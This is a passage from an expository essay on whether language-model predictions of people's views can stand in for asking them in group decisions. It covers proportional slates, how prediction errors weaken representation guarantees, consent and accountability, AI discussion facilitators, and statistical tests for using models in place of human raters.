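The proof for the Borda rule also requires errors about different voters to be independent. This is a reasonable approximation for the food charity, which trained a separate model on each stakeholder's answers, although those models could all miss the same fact about a recipient. The assumption is much less plausible when one language model predicts everybody's views. The Borda rule wouldn't save the night bus either, because with two options it is the same as a majority vote. Adding more people reduces a different error, which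 comes from chance in who takes part. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that Borda scores from a random sample of users get closer to those of the whole population as the sample grows.

### Guaranteeing each group a statement

A voting rule can select only from the options put to a vote. If nobody drafts a statement that night workers would support, even perfect predictions of their votes won't help them. *Generative social choice*, Fish and colleagues' framework, therefore covers both writing the options and choosing among them. The process produces a short list of statements, called a slate, rather than a single compromise, and each statement represents an equal share of the people.

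The process uses two kinds of query to a language model. In a *generative query*, the model receives a set of people and a number *r*, and must find the statement whose *r*th-highest rating among those people would be as high as possible. In a *discriminative query*, it must predict how highly one person would rate one statement.

Suppose 100 people need a slate of five statements, each of which should represent 20 of them. The process first looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It adds this statement to the slate, assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings, and repeats this with the other 80 until everyone has a statement.

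If the model answers every query perfectly, the slate satisfies a condition called *balanced justified representation*. Let $u_i(\alpha)$ be person *i*'s rating of statement $\alpha$, and let $\omega(i)$ be the statement assigned to that person. With *n* people and *k* statements, there must be no group *S*, possible statement $\alpha$ and rating $\theta$ for which

$$|S|\ge \frac{n}{k},\qquad u_i(\alpha)\ge\theta \quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\omega(i))<\theta\quad\text{for every } i \text{ in } S$$

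In the example, if 20 people would all give some statement at least a 5, the process must assign at least one of them to a statement they rate 5 or higher. When the first of the 20 receives a statement, all 20 are still waiting, so the generative query could return the statement they all rate 5 or higher. If it returns a different one, that statement must be at least as good for the 20 people who receive it, so this first person also rates it 5 or higher.

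The condition protects large, like-minded groups from being ignored completely, but it is satisfied once one member of the group has a good enough statement. It does not protect a group of 19 or a lone dissenter.

A language model also can't read the opinions of a whole country in one prompt. Fish and colleagues prove that if each generative query covers too few people, no process can guarantee representation for every possible pattern of opinion. The proof uses very artificial patterns, with a separate statement for almost any random collection of people. If opinions have a more limited structure, the process can use random samples whose size depends on the number of statements and the complexity of opinion, but not on the size of the population.

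### Testing the predictions and the slate

Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion to measure how far a real model's answers fall short of perfect ones. Participants spent a median of 26 minutes on their answers and rated five example statements from 0 to 6. GPT-4o then predicted each rating from the person's written answers and their ratings of the other four statements. Its average error was 0.93 points. When two real ratings differed, GPT-4o put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time.

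The researchers also checked whether the model was just recognising popular statements or generous raters. It was still 83.3 per cent accurate when both ratings were of the same statement and 87.4 per cent accurate when both came from the same person. A program that used only each rater's generosity and each statement's popularity could, in principle, beat chance in both checks. But such a program would probably not do this well on abortion, where people who like one side's statement usually dislike the other's.

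The researchers generated a slate of five statements from these answers and asked a new sample of 100 people to rate them. They then matched 20 people to each statement to maximise the average rating, which was 5.31 out of 6. Of the 100 people, 84 felt that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The matching somewhat inflates both figures, because it favours pairing people with statements they happened to rate highly.

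Most of this success doesn't depend on the elaborate process. A slate that GPT-4o wrote from one prompt, with the same matching, averaged 5.15 and satisfied 78 people equally well. The process did better at avoiding neglected groups. The researchers looked for the largest group whose members would all have given at least a certain rating to a statement from the other slate but rated their own statement below that level. This group had five members for the process's slate and nine for the single-prompt slate, both well under the 20 needed to violate the guarantee. However, the researchers could compare each slate with only five alternatives, and the guarantee covers every statement anyone could write.

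### Why an error can count twice

The original guarantee no longer holds if the model's answers are imperfect. Boehmer and colleagues designed a new process whose guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow. The process also limits the total number of words, so that a fifth of the people can claim about a fifth of the text.

Suppose every predicted rating is within $\beta$ points of the real one. The new process first looks for statements that enough people seem to give the top rating, then lowers the required rating step by step. A group can lose up to $\beta$ points in two places.

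If the model's predictions can be off by $\beta=1$ point, a group can end up with a statement its members rate 2 points lower than one they could have had. For example, if they would all rate a statement 5 but the model predicts a 4 for each of them, the statement doesn't qualify while the process requires a 5. When the requirement falls to 4, a different statement may qualify because the model predicts a 4 for it, although they would actually rate it 3.

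If the generative query also returns statements that are up to $\delta$ points worse than they should be, the possible loss rises to $2\beta+\delta$. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no process using equally inaccurate answers can guarantee a smaller loss, because the answers may not distinguish better statements from worse ones. For example, even when $\delta$ is 0, if the model predicts a 4 for two statements whose correct ratings are 5 and 3, the process has no basis for choosing the better one.

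Other errors increase how large a group must be to be protected. Suppose the generative query finds statements with only 80 per cent of the possible support, and considers only statements up to 80 per cent of the permitted length. A group then has to be $1/(0.8\times0.8)\approx1.56$ times as large for the guarantee to apply.

These are worst cases and are hard to connect with measured accuracy. The 0.93 points in the abortion survey is an average error, whereas $\beta$ must cover the largest error for any person and statement. If a single prediction is wrong by 3 points, the guarantee allows a loss of 6 points, which is the full range of the 0 to 6 scale, so it gives no protection.

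Simulations give a better idea of what typically happens. Boehmer and colleagues created 60 artificial people with random positions on five issues and ran the process 100 times at each level of error. With perfect answers, no run violated the exact guarantee of proportional representation. With small errors, including predictions wrong by up to one point, 45 runs did. Average satisfaction fell only from 4.49 to 4.26, so a designer who monitored only the average would have missed most of the damage to representation. With predictions wrong by up to two points and larger errors in writing the statements, all 100 runs violated the guarantee.

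The researchers also built a working version, PROSE (the Proportional Slate Engine), and tested it on three sets of drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The statements PROSE assigned had average ratings of 3.39 to 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.54 to 3.28 for four simpler methods. PROSE had the higher average in all 16 comparisons, and in 14 of them the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

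However, GPT-4o predicted those ratings; they did not come from reviewers or residents. Its prompt was longer than the prompt used to choose the statements. Boehmer and colleagues emphasise that the two predictors had a relatively low correlation, which makes it less likely that the second repeated the first one's mistakes. But two accurate predictors of the same opinions would agree closely, so a low correlation also means that at least one of them is often wrong. The test is better evidence for PROSE's method of building a slate than for the claim that the people concerned would feel well represented.

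For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't rely on predictions. Participants would vote on one another's own statements as well as on the generated slate, and the group would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a neglected group. This check could still miss a better statement that nobody had written. It would also take up much of the time that the predictions were supposed to save. In a group of 100, spending a minute on every other participant's statement would take each person 99 minutes.

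## Whether an accurate prediction can replace asking people

If a model made none of those errors and could always predict how Ana, Ben and Carla would answer, some objections to using it in their place would disappear. But by answering, people also do things that a prediction can't do for them, such as agreeing to an outcome.

### What asking costs

Consulting people properly is expensive and often reaches few of them. A citizens' assembly, in which residents meet to deliberate on a policy, often has room for only 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) puts the usual acceptance rate for invitations at 8 to 13 per cent. Even a single meeting can require a paid facilitator. Among the 316 American meeting facilitators looked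 up for *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), the middle half charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day.

These burdens are a reason to ask people less often or more efficiently, but not to stop asking. Language models can help make asking more efficient. Fulay and colleagues had software conduct more than 90 spoken interviews of about 45 minutes each in two days. This saves the interviewer's time but not the participant's, so it wouldn't help a charity that has to make a hundred decisions a day. Accurate predictions would also strengthen the case for AI votes on behalf of people who don't take part, because the tram's false lead came entirely from prediction errors.

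### Whether a model can judge better than people

Human evaluators have interests and make mistakes, so a model might do better than the people it replaces. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) tested this using data from an earlier experiment in which supervisors rated workers who had typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, ten to a page. Each supervisor saw a worker's result on one random page and knew that workers averaged 42.5 correct images out of 100. The supervisor then rated the worker from 0 to 100, and the rating was supposed to match the worker's score on all ten pages. Some supervisors also knew that a higher rating would earn the worker a bigger bonus.

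One page is a noisy signal, because a worker may have been unlucky or had less time for it. If a worker got 3 out of 10, the best estimate of the total is therefore between 30 and the average of 42.5. The researchers' regressions imply the following average ratings for such a worker.

| | No bonus at stake | Bonus at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Human supervisors | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36 | 36 |

GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave ratings very close to the best possible estimates, and the bonus made no difference to its ratings. They were closer to the workers' true scores than the supervisors' ratings were, by an average of about 9 points without a bonus and about 13 with one.

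Without a bonus, the supervisors were almost right on average. Most of their extra error came from differences between supervisors who saw the same result, and averaging several of them would have removed much of it. The study therefore shows that the model is more accurate than one supervisor, but it might not be more accurate than a panel.

The advantage also depended on having something definite to estimate. When Rilke and Sliwka asked the same model to rate the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies and give the lowest rating to the worst fifth, it gave that rating to only one of them (0.2 per cent). When it rated five executives at once, the figure rose only to 0.8 per cent. Human managers are similarly reluctant to use low ratings. But when the model rated job applications of deliberately varied quality five at a time, it came close to putting a fifth of them in each category.

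Perceived fairness is more like the second case. It also differs from the supervisors' ratings, which could be wrong because each worker had a true score. If Carla thinks a choice of restaurant is unfair, no true score could show that she has misjudged her own view, so a model that predicts she will find it fair has made a bad prediction. In the bonus condition, a good stand-in for the supervisors would have added about ten points to every rating. GPT-5-mini didn't, which made its ratings of the work more accurate than the supervisors' but less accurate as predictions of what the supervisors would say.

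People can be wrong about the facts that some claims of fairness depend on, such as whether a division leaves anyone envious given the stated values, or how often each friend has got their way this year. Their interests can also affect their judgement. Chugunova and Luhan's participants found a division fairer once they learned how much cash it gave them. A group that wants an impartial judgement therefore has a good reason not to rely on its members' ratings. But such a group wants something other than its members' view of fairness, so a designer who supplies an impartial verdict shouldn't present it as a prediction of what the members think.

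### Being heard and losing

People accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they think the process was fair. Political scientists use the term *losers' consent* for the losing side's acceptance that a result is legitimate. A system that predicts people's views instead of asking them might lose this acceptance even if its predictions are perfect.

Fulay and colleagues studied losers' consent with 181 people recruited online in the United States. The participants voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and then always saw a decision that went against them. About half had previously talked to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. About half saw a visualisation between the vote and the decision. It placed interviewees on a chart by their predicted support for the proposal and played recordings in which they described their own experiences. The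 predictions were 82 per cent accurate. Some participants received both treatments and some neither, so there were four groups of 42 to 48 people.

Among people who hadn't been interviewed, the visualisation raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. It also seemed to make people more willing to comply (0.34) and feel more heard (0.29), but the evidence for these effects was weaker (p = 0.06 for both). The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on most other measures.

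More surprisingly, the estimates imply that the visualisation raised trust by only 0.18 standard deviations among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If that's right, giving people a voice may raise their expectations of a decision as well as their willingness to accept it.

The experiment doesn't test replacement directly, because everyone had voted and nobody faced a decision based on predictions alone. The comparison was also weak, because the other group saw only an announcement of the result. But the visualisation increased trust even though it used predicted support. People may mind a prediction less when they can see it and hear the person it describes.

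The researchers put every participant on the losing side by choosing which interviewees each one saw. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. Participants' trust in the process rose even though the researchers had fixed its result. This weakens the argument that we should ask people because asking makes them accept the outcome, since a convincing display might do the same. A better reason to ask people is that their answers can change the decision.

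### Consent, hidden weights and accountability

Revel and Pénigaud discuss *Franchise*, a story by Isaac Asimov in which a computer interviews a single citizen and then decides who will run the country for the next year. Even if the computer is always right about what the voters want, their consent, among other things, seems to be missing. Knowing that a friend would lend me her car doesn't give me her permission to take it.

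People can give permission in advance, however. Ana, Ben and Carla could agree to let an app choose where they eat on Fridays, and they would then have consented to each choice much as if they had left it to Ben. Revel and Pénigaud would reply that consent must be informed, so people have to understand the rules by which they hand over power. Everyone can see how "one person, one vote" works and knows that everyone else can too. But when a language model turns a thousand opinions into a verdict, nobody can check whether it gave them equal weight.

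This objection is strong against a system that goes straight from opinions to a verdict. It is weaker if the model only predicts each person's ballot and a published rule counts the ballots, as in the food charity's system. Members can then check the count and, if the system lets them, correct their own ballots. If the predictions are accurate, everyone has an equal vote, although members would still need some way to know that the predictions are accurate.

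Accountability is harder to build in. Revel and Pénigaud argue that a language model can't be held accountable for a decision, because it can produce plausible reasons for almost any choice and has no stable commitments to be held to. They admit that people also rationalise, but officials and judges can be held responsible for misapplying their principles. The practical answer is to hold the organisation that uses the model responsible. This works when a named person makes the final choice, as the charity's dispatchers did. It works much less well when an official can say that the residents wanted the outcome and the model only reported it.

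Greater accuracy could make that last problem worse. In a democracy, the losers can always campaign against a result by claiming that it doesn't fully express what the people want. Revel and Pénigaud think a government that everyone believes matches the people's will perfectly is more dangerous than one that visibly falls short, because opponents of the first seem to be resisting their own wishes. If people also regard the model as superintelligent, nobody may feel qualified to disagree with it. Revel and Pénigaud recommend using such models as a compass that helps a society explore its options, and never letting them make binding decisions.

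The worry that opponents of a plan will lose their standing is serious, but it concerns how people treat a prediction more than the prediction itself. An accurate model would predict that 45 per cent of residents oppose the plan, and its prediction would change if they changed their minds. Opponents lose their standing only if an official presents the majority's view as everyone's.

### Views that change as people talk

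Revel and Pénigaud doubt the assumption, made in the argument so far, that everyone already has a view for the model to predict. People's stated preferences depend on which options they see and how they are asked. For example, a secret ballot can give a different result from a public one, because secrecy protects voters from pressure while a public vote makes them answer to their neighbours, and neither result is obviously what the voters really prefer.

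Some views change less easily. In the losers' consent experiment, people who saw the visualisation said it had shifted their opinions somewhat, but their measured support for the policies hardly changed. Most adults have probably thought about the minimum wage before, but they are less likely to have a settled view on how to divide money among three particular charities, or on which of two unfamiliar restaurants would be fair to Carla.

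A designer could respond by predicting what people would think after a discussion, but discussions can go differently. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found this with groups of three who helped to divide a real donation of $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, the members individually divided a budget among three charities, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes, then divided it again. In the larger of the paper's two studies, each of 225 groups had one round with no facilitator, one with a language model that summarised the discussion, and one with a model that followed a list of principles and asked questions, for example when people agreed without giving reasons.

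One charity, the Global Fund for Women, received 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The researchers read the transcripts and suggest that the facilitators kept restating splits that participants had proposed, which gave unusual proposals more influence. They treat the result as exploratory. They had 18 chances to find a shift, one for each pairing of nine charities with two facilitators, but both shifts had p-values below 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

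Parisi and colleagues call this *algorithmic steering*. Nobody can know whether the groups without a facilitator reached the right answer and the others were led away from it, as the term suggests. An unassisted discussion also depends on accidents, such as who types first. So when a stand-in model predicts what a group would decide after talking, there may be several correct answers, one for each way of running the discussion. The designer has to pick one, and that choice may move money from one charity to another.

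### Helping a group to judge

The facilitators in that experiment are models that help people reach a judgement instead of predicting it. The group's members still decide, so the objections about consent and accountability mostly no longer apply. It is less clear whether the help improves decisions.

Researchers often test such help with a *hidden profile*, a task in which each member has only some of the facts and the group can identify the best option only by combining them. Alsobay and colleagues gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities for a sporting event. Each member's facts made the same inferior city look best. Some groups had a facilitator, either a person or GPT-4o, who knew none of the facts and had instructions to encourage everyone to contribute and to track pros and cons.

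Groups helped by GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39 per cent of the groups without help. But only 23 per cent of the GPT-4o groups chose the best city, compared with 31 per cent of the groups without help, a difference that chance could easily explain. If the GPT-4o groups had chosen by counting the good and bad points raised in their own discussions, 63 per cent would have chosen the best city. The groups seem to have given too much weight to facts about the city they already favoured.

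Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5 facilitator in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, an experiment in which 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. The facilitator didn't know how the candidates compared. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and argued for another candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5 per cent of the groups with a facilitator and 32.6 per cent of those without.

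Several differences could explain the contrast. Members of the hiring groups started with facts that favoured three different candidates, including the right one, so they had a reason to keep talking, whereas the city groups all started with the same wrong favourite. The hiring groups also knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Their facilitator used a newer model and challenged early agreement. Finally, a hiring group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and groups with a facilitator were more likely to be unanimous about any candidate, so some of the improvement may have come from helping people to agree.

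Both tasks had a correct answer, which a question of fairness often lacks. Córdova and colleagues leave open whether their facilitator would help on a question that has no correct answer. In the charity experiment, which had no correct answer, the facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. Agreement had little room to rise, because the median group already scored 91 out of 100 after its first discussion.

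### Whether satisfaction is the right target

Most participants in the charity experiment preferred having a facilitator, even though the facilitator didn't measurably increase agreement and changed where some of the money went. A system that chose procedures by predicted satisfaction would therefore add a facilitator to every meeting.

Many of these participants said that the facilitator made the discussion more inclusive, which was the second most common reason for liking each facilitator, after its summaries or its questions. Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion, because the members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal as before, and the three members sent 14 messages in total per discussion instead of 15. That seems too harsh, because counting messages can't show whether anyone noticed what a person wrote, and a member who writes one message and sees it in the summary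 may be right to feel more included. But the figures do show that satisfaction isn't a reliable measure of equal participation.

The hiring experiment gives another example of satisfaction differing from performance. In some groups, everyone saw the facilitator's messages, and in others each member had a private facilitator. Participants rated the shared facilitator higher on all eight questions about it, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. But 26 of 46 groups chose correctly in each condition. Groups with a shared facilitator brought up slightly more of the hidden facts about the best candidate (2.3 against 1.9, a difference that could be chance), so the private facilitators may have been better at helping groups use what they knew to decide correctly. Córdova and colleagues present this as exploratory. Choosing the more popular design would not have reduced accuracy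 here, but the ratings did not show how the two designs differed.

Whether predicted satisfaction is a sensible target depends on what the group is trying to achieve. It is sensible for a dinner, where enjoyment is most of the point. A hiring committee wants the best candidate, and its members' satisfaction with the meeting is at most a bonus. When heirs divide an estate or a city divides its budget, some people have claims that don't depend on how pleased anyone is, and the division can fail to meet those claims even if most people are satisfied.

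### From a Friday dinner to a binding decision

Most of the arguments against replacement weaken when a choice is minor and easy to reverse. If the app picks a poor restaurant, the friends can leave or delete the app. They don't need a detailed explanation of how it weighed their tastes, no one has much to answer for, and if they change their minds, they lose one evening. But the argument that replacement saves time is also weak here, because three friends can ask one another in a minute. Replacement is most attractive when there are many small decisions, such as the charity's donations, and few people want a say in each one. Even then, small errors can add up, and a hundred misdirected deliveries a day can determine which neighbourhoods get food.

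The case for asking people is stronger when a decision is binding, meaning that people must obey it whether they agree or not. An assembly that costs $300,000 is expensive for choosing the design of a bench, but it is only 0.3 per cent of a $100 million budget. Consent and accountability also matter more because nobody can opt out, and people who change their minds may have to live with the result for years. Participants whom Fulay and colleagues interviewed welcomed AI for collecting and summarising views but did not want it to make the final decision, especially when the stakes were high.

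A binding decision doesn't weaken the argument from bias in the same way, because it gives human evaluators more to gain from a slanted judgement. A model could be a useful check on evaluators whose judgements can be compared with facts, such as the supervisors who inflated ratings when a bonus was at stake. It could flag an unusual rating and leave a person to explain or change it.

The stakes can also differ between members of a group. Restaurant A is a low-risk choice for Ana and Ben, but Carla may have an allergy. Even if the model correctly predicts her rating of 1, Ana and Ben can't tell from that number whether she has one.

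## How to test a model before it replaces human judges

Even friends who use an app to choose a restaurant need some idea of how good its predictions are. People disagree with one another, so a model that matches their answers only 68 per cent of the time may be about as good as another person. Two statistical tests account for this disagreement by comparing the model with a human rater instead of a perfect score.

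### Leaving out one person at a time

The first test checks whether a model represents a panel of human raters at least as well as one of the panel's own members does (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*). It needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 cases.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan each judge whether 100 restaurant choices are fair, and a model judges them too. The researcher first leaves out Ana, then counts how many of the other three agree with her on each case and how many agree with the model. If Ben, Carla and the model call a choice fair while Dan and Ana call it unfair, the model matches two of the three and Ana matches one, so the model does better on that case. (For ratings on a scale, the researcher compares distances from the other people's ratings instead.)

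Over all 100 cases, the model might do better in 30 and Ana in 20, with 50 ties. A tie counts for both sides, so the model does at least as well as Ana in 80 per cent of cases, and Ana does at least as well as the model in 70 per cent. If $\rho_{\text{model}}$ and $\rho_{\text{person}}$ are these two shares, the model wins against Ana when the data show, beyond what chance would easily explain, that

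$$\rho_{\text{model}}>\rho_{\text{person}}-\varepsilon$$

The researcher then puts Ana back, leaves out Ben, and continues until everyone has been left out once. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people, after a correction for running several comparisons.

The number $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 if the humans are crowd workers, 0.15 if they have some training and 0.2 if they are experts, who cost more. When they varied the allowance for four models, nearly all of the models passed in nearly every case above 0.3 and failed in nearly every case below 0.05. A pass is therefore convincing only if the developer fixed the allowance before seeing the results and can defend it.

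The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten sets of human judgements. At least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on a task of naming how two words are related, although it matched the majority's answer only 39 per cent of the time. The task had 16 options, and two people agreed on only 33 per cent of cases. GPT-4o failed on a task of choosing the better of two chatbot conversations, although it matched the majority 68 per cent of the time. Sample size may explain part of this contrast, because each person judged only about half as many cases in the conversation task.

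A model can also pass one question and fail another about the same text. When experts assessed replies to queer teenagers who had asked for support, all six models passed the question of whether a reply was sensitive, but all six failed four of the other nine questions. The questions they failed often required emotional understanding or a grasp of context. So a model that predicts satisfaction well still needs a separate test on fairness.

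### Putting the model on a panel

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to judge many of the same cases. That rules out data such as Community Notes ratings, where volunteers choose what to rate. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by comparing whole panels.

They draw three human answers at random for each case, then make a second panel by replacing one of the three with the model's answer. They measure agreement across all the panels of each kind as

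$$R=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement they observe within panels and $D_e$ is the disagreement they would expect by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. With panels of three, the model passes if

$$R_{\text{mixed}}+0.1\,(1-R_{\text{human}})>R_{\text{human}}$$

If human agreement is 0.40, the allowance is 0.06, so agreement on the mixed panels must be above 0.34. To account for chance, the researchers repeat the calculation 300 times, each time with new samples of cases and answers, and require the condition to hold in about 95 per cent of the repetitions.

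Omar and colleagues tested 201 combinations of 18 models and 20 sets of judgements. The models passed in 71 combinations (35 per cent), or in 95 (47 per cent) when each model used its best prompt. The second figure is probably a little too high, since trying up to five prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed at inferring a restaurant review's star rating, but none passed at rating how persuasive a text was.

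About 100 cases were often enough. Models that passed with 300 cases typically needed only 111 to pass. In simulations with known correct answers, a model that was more accurate than the human raters passed 88 per cent of the time with 100 cases and 98 per cent of the time with 200. Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a share of the treasure is acceptable, need more cases, because even with 200 the more accurate model passed only 82 per cent of the time.

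The test means little if people hardly agree. In the simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but passed in 62 to 92 per cent of runs when agreement was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement was below that level in most of their data sets where people chose between AI-generated outputs such as images or recordings. Judgements of fairness could be just as divided, so a designer should measure human agreement before testing a model.

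### How a model can pass by erasing dissent

Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets the best possible score on their test by always giving the majority's answer, or the mean if the answers are numbers. This is reasonable when each case has a correct answer and disagreement is mostly error. But when people disagree about what is fair, the test rewards models for imitating the most common answer, as the fine-tuned pirate models did.

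Suppose ten residents judge 100 decisions about bus timetables. The six day workers call every decision fair, and the four night workers call every decision unfair. When the researcher leaves out a night worker, a model that always answers "fair" matches six of the remaining nine people, while the night worker matches three. When the researcher leaves out a day worker, the model and the day worker each match five of the remaining nine, and the allowance turns this tie into a win for the model. The model therefore beats all ten residents, even though it never gives the night workers' answer.

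A model that answered "fair" in 60 of the cases and "unfair" in 40 would reproduce the division of opinion but fail the test. It would beat the four night workers, but it would lose to the six day workers because each "unfair" matches only four of the remaining nine people. The test scores one answer per case, which can't represent a split. Dissenters are also the easiest to beat, since they match the fewest others.

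A model can even pass without distinguishing between cases. In one set of summaries, experts gave the top mark for consistency 89 per cent of the time, and Calderon and colleagues point out that a model that always gave the top mark would pass. They propose giving more weight to cases where the majority chose an answer that is rare across the set. If the majority calls 90 of 100 shares acceptable, each of the other ten counts nine times as much. This would expose a model that accepts everything, but it wouldn't help the night workers, because the weights still depend on the majority's answer. For subjective questions, they suggest giving extra weight to raters from minority groups, or to cases where a single person objects. The designer then has to decide whose objections deserve the extra weight.

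The panel test has the same weakness. In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement within the panel was higher with the model than without it. Omar and colleagues see this as a sign that the model may be better than another human rater. On photographs with known correct labels, the test did tend to pass the more accurate models. When raters judge fairness, however, higher agreement may only mean that the model has replaced a dissenting answer with the usual one.

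The researchers simulated this problem with two groups of raters who held different views. Models that followed the larger group passed at high rates, while models that followed a much smaller group rarely passed, even if they reproduced its views accurately. The researchers also used real data from 123 people who had judged whether 350 chatbot conversations were safe. Four models passed when panels were drawn from all the raters, but only one passed within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx raters. They missed narrowly, and 13 tests give a model 13 chances to fail, so this is weak evidence about any one group, but it does show that a model can pass overall without passing within every group.

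Omar and colleagues also offer a stricter version of the test, which fails a model that raises agreement by more than the allowance. It needs many more cases. A simulated model exactly as accurate as the humans passed only 36 per cent of the time with 200 cases and 52 per cent with 300.

Both tests also treat raters as interchangeable observers, but only Carla can report how satisfied she is with her own dinner. When a model predicts a member's vote or satisfaction, a designer should compare each prediction with that member's own answer. The natural benchmark is how often people give the same answer when asked again a week later.

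### Four further measurements

The most obvious addition is to measure accuracy for each subgroup, but this requires oversampling small groups. If a tenth of 200 ratings come from night workers, the designer has only 20 of their ratings, and a measured accuracy of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 5 points takes about 250 ratings from night workers. The subgroups should include people who tend to dissent as well as demographic categories, because a model can be equally accurate for men and women while failing to identify the people of either sex who object.

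Testers should also report results separately according to how much people agree. Suppose a model is right in 95 per cent of the cases where nearly everyone gives the same verdict, and in 55 per cent of the cases where people are divided. If three quarters of the cases are clear, its overall accuracy is 85 per cent, even though it is barely better than a coin flip on the divided cases, where a group most needs help.

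The third measurement compares the distribution of answers within each case. A model can match the overall distribution without matching any particular case, as the shuffled ratings showed. Comparing the average for each case would catch many such models, but not the one in the shuffled example.

| | People's ratings | Model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant X | Half −2, half 2 | All 0 |
| Restaurant Y | All 0 | Half −2, half 2 |

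Every average here is 0, and the two sets of ratings are identical when pooled. Yet the model predicts that nobody would mind X, which half the people dislike. Measuring the Wasserstein distance separately for each restaurant shows an error of 2 points for both. This measurement requires several human ratings per case, and small samples of people differ by chance. A designer can estimate that chance difference by randomly splitting the human raters into two halves and measuring the distance between their ratings.

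For a system that makes decisions, the most direct measurement is the share of final decisions that change when predictions replace people's answers. The designer runs the whole pipeline once with each and compares the winners. The designer should also record who loses when the winner changes, since the changes may all go against the same people. The test needs a reasonable number of groups, because even if none of 50 decisions changes, the true rate could still be as high as 6 per cent.

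### High correlations and the wrong leaders

Research on search engines shows why final decisions need their own check. To compare search systems, researchers need labels that show which documents are relevant to each query. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025) used five years of data in which people had labelled the documents for some queries and GPT-4 had labelled them for others.

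The two sets of labels produced similar rankings of the systems, with correlations from 0.62 to 0.90 depending on the year and the scoring method. Agreement was often worse at the top of the ranking. It was as low as 0.11 in one year on a scale from 0 to 1, using a measure that emphasizes the first few places. Some systems' positions differed by more than 40 places between the two rankings.

GPT-4's labels also produced statistically significant differences in 54 to 94 per cent of the pairs of systems that had none under the human labels. Much of this arose because GPT-4 labelled more queries, and smaller differences can be detected with more data. With equal numbers of queries, the range was still 36 to 72 per cent.

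Otero and colleagues call these results false positives, which may be too strong. A difference too small to detect with the human labels can still be real, and the two sets of labels covered different queries. A second set of human labels on new queries would also disagree somewhat with the first, and the study doesn't measure how much. The poor agreement about the leading systems is the clearer warning for group decisions, because a group chooses among its leading candidates and a high overall correlation can hide mistakes about them.

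In the experiments by Calderon and colleagues, models and experts rated news summaries on qualities such as coherence and relevance. The correlations between the models' ratings and the experts' ranged from 0.12 to 0.54. No model passed the test at first, but two passed after the researchers added four rated examples to the prompt. Whether a summary fairly represents a group's discussion is probably harder to judge, so a designer shouldn't assume that a general-purpose model can do it.

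### Correcting an average with a few human ratings

To learn how fair residents find its decisions overall, a city needs only an average rating across cases. Even a biased model can help estimate this average if people rate a random sample of the cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023).

Suppose a model rates the fairness of 10,000 decisions from −3 to 3, and its average rating is 0.82. People and the model both rate another 200 decisions, and people's ratings are on average 0.30 lower than the model's. The corrected estimate of people's average rating for the 10,000 decisions is 0.82 − 0.30 = 0.52.

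The correction is itself uncertain, because it comes from only 200 decisions. If the differences between human and model ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, and the model's ratings have one of 1.5, the variance of the corrected estimate is

$$\frac{1.2^2}{200}+\frac{1.5^2}{10{,}000}=0.0072+0.0002=0.0074$$

An average of *n* human ratings with a standard deviation of 1.7 has a variance of $1.7^2/n$, which reaches the same value when *n* is about 390. With the model, 200 human ratings therefore give an estimate as precise as about 390 would without it.

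More model ratings would hardly help, because almost all of the variance comes from the first term, which depends only on the 200 decisions that people rated. Even with unlimited model ratings, the estimate would be only about as precise as the average of 400 human ratings. If the model's ratings had the same spread as people's but were unrelated to them, the differences would have a standard deviation of about 2.3. The corrected estimate would then be only as precise as the average of 111 human ratings, so the designer would do better to ignore the model and average the 200 human ratings.

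In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a more general limit on using a judge model to help measure another model's accuracy. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's errors can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

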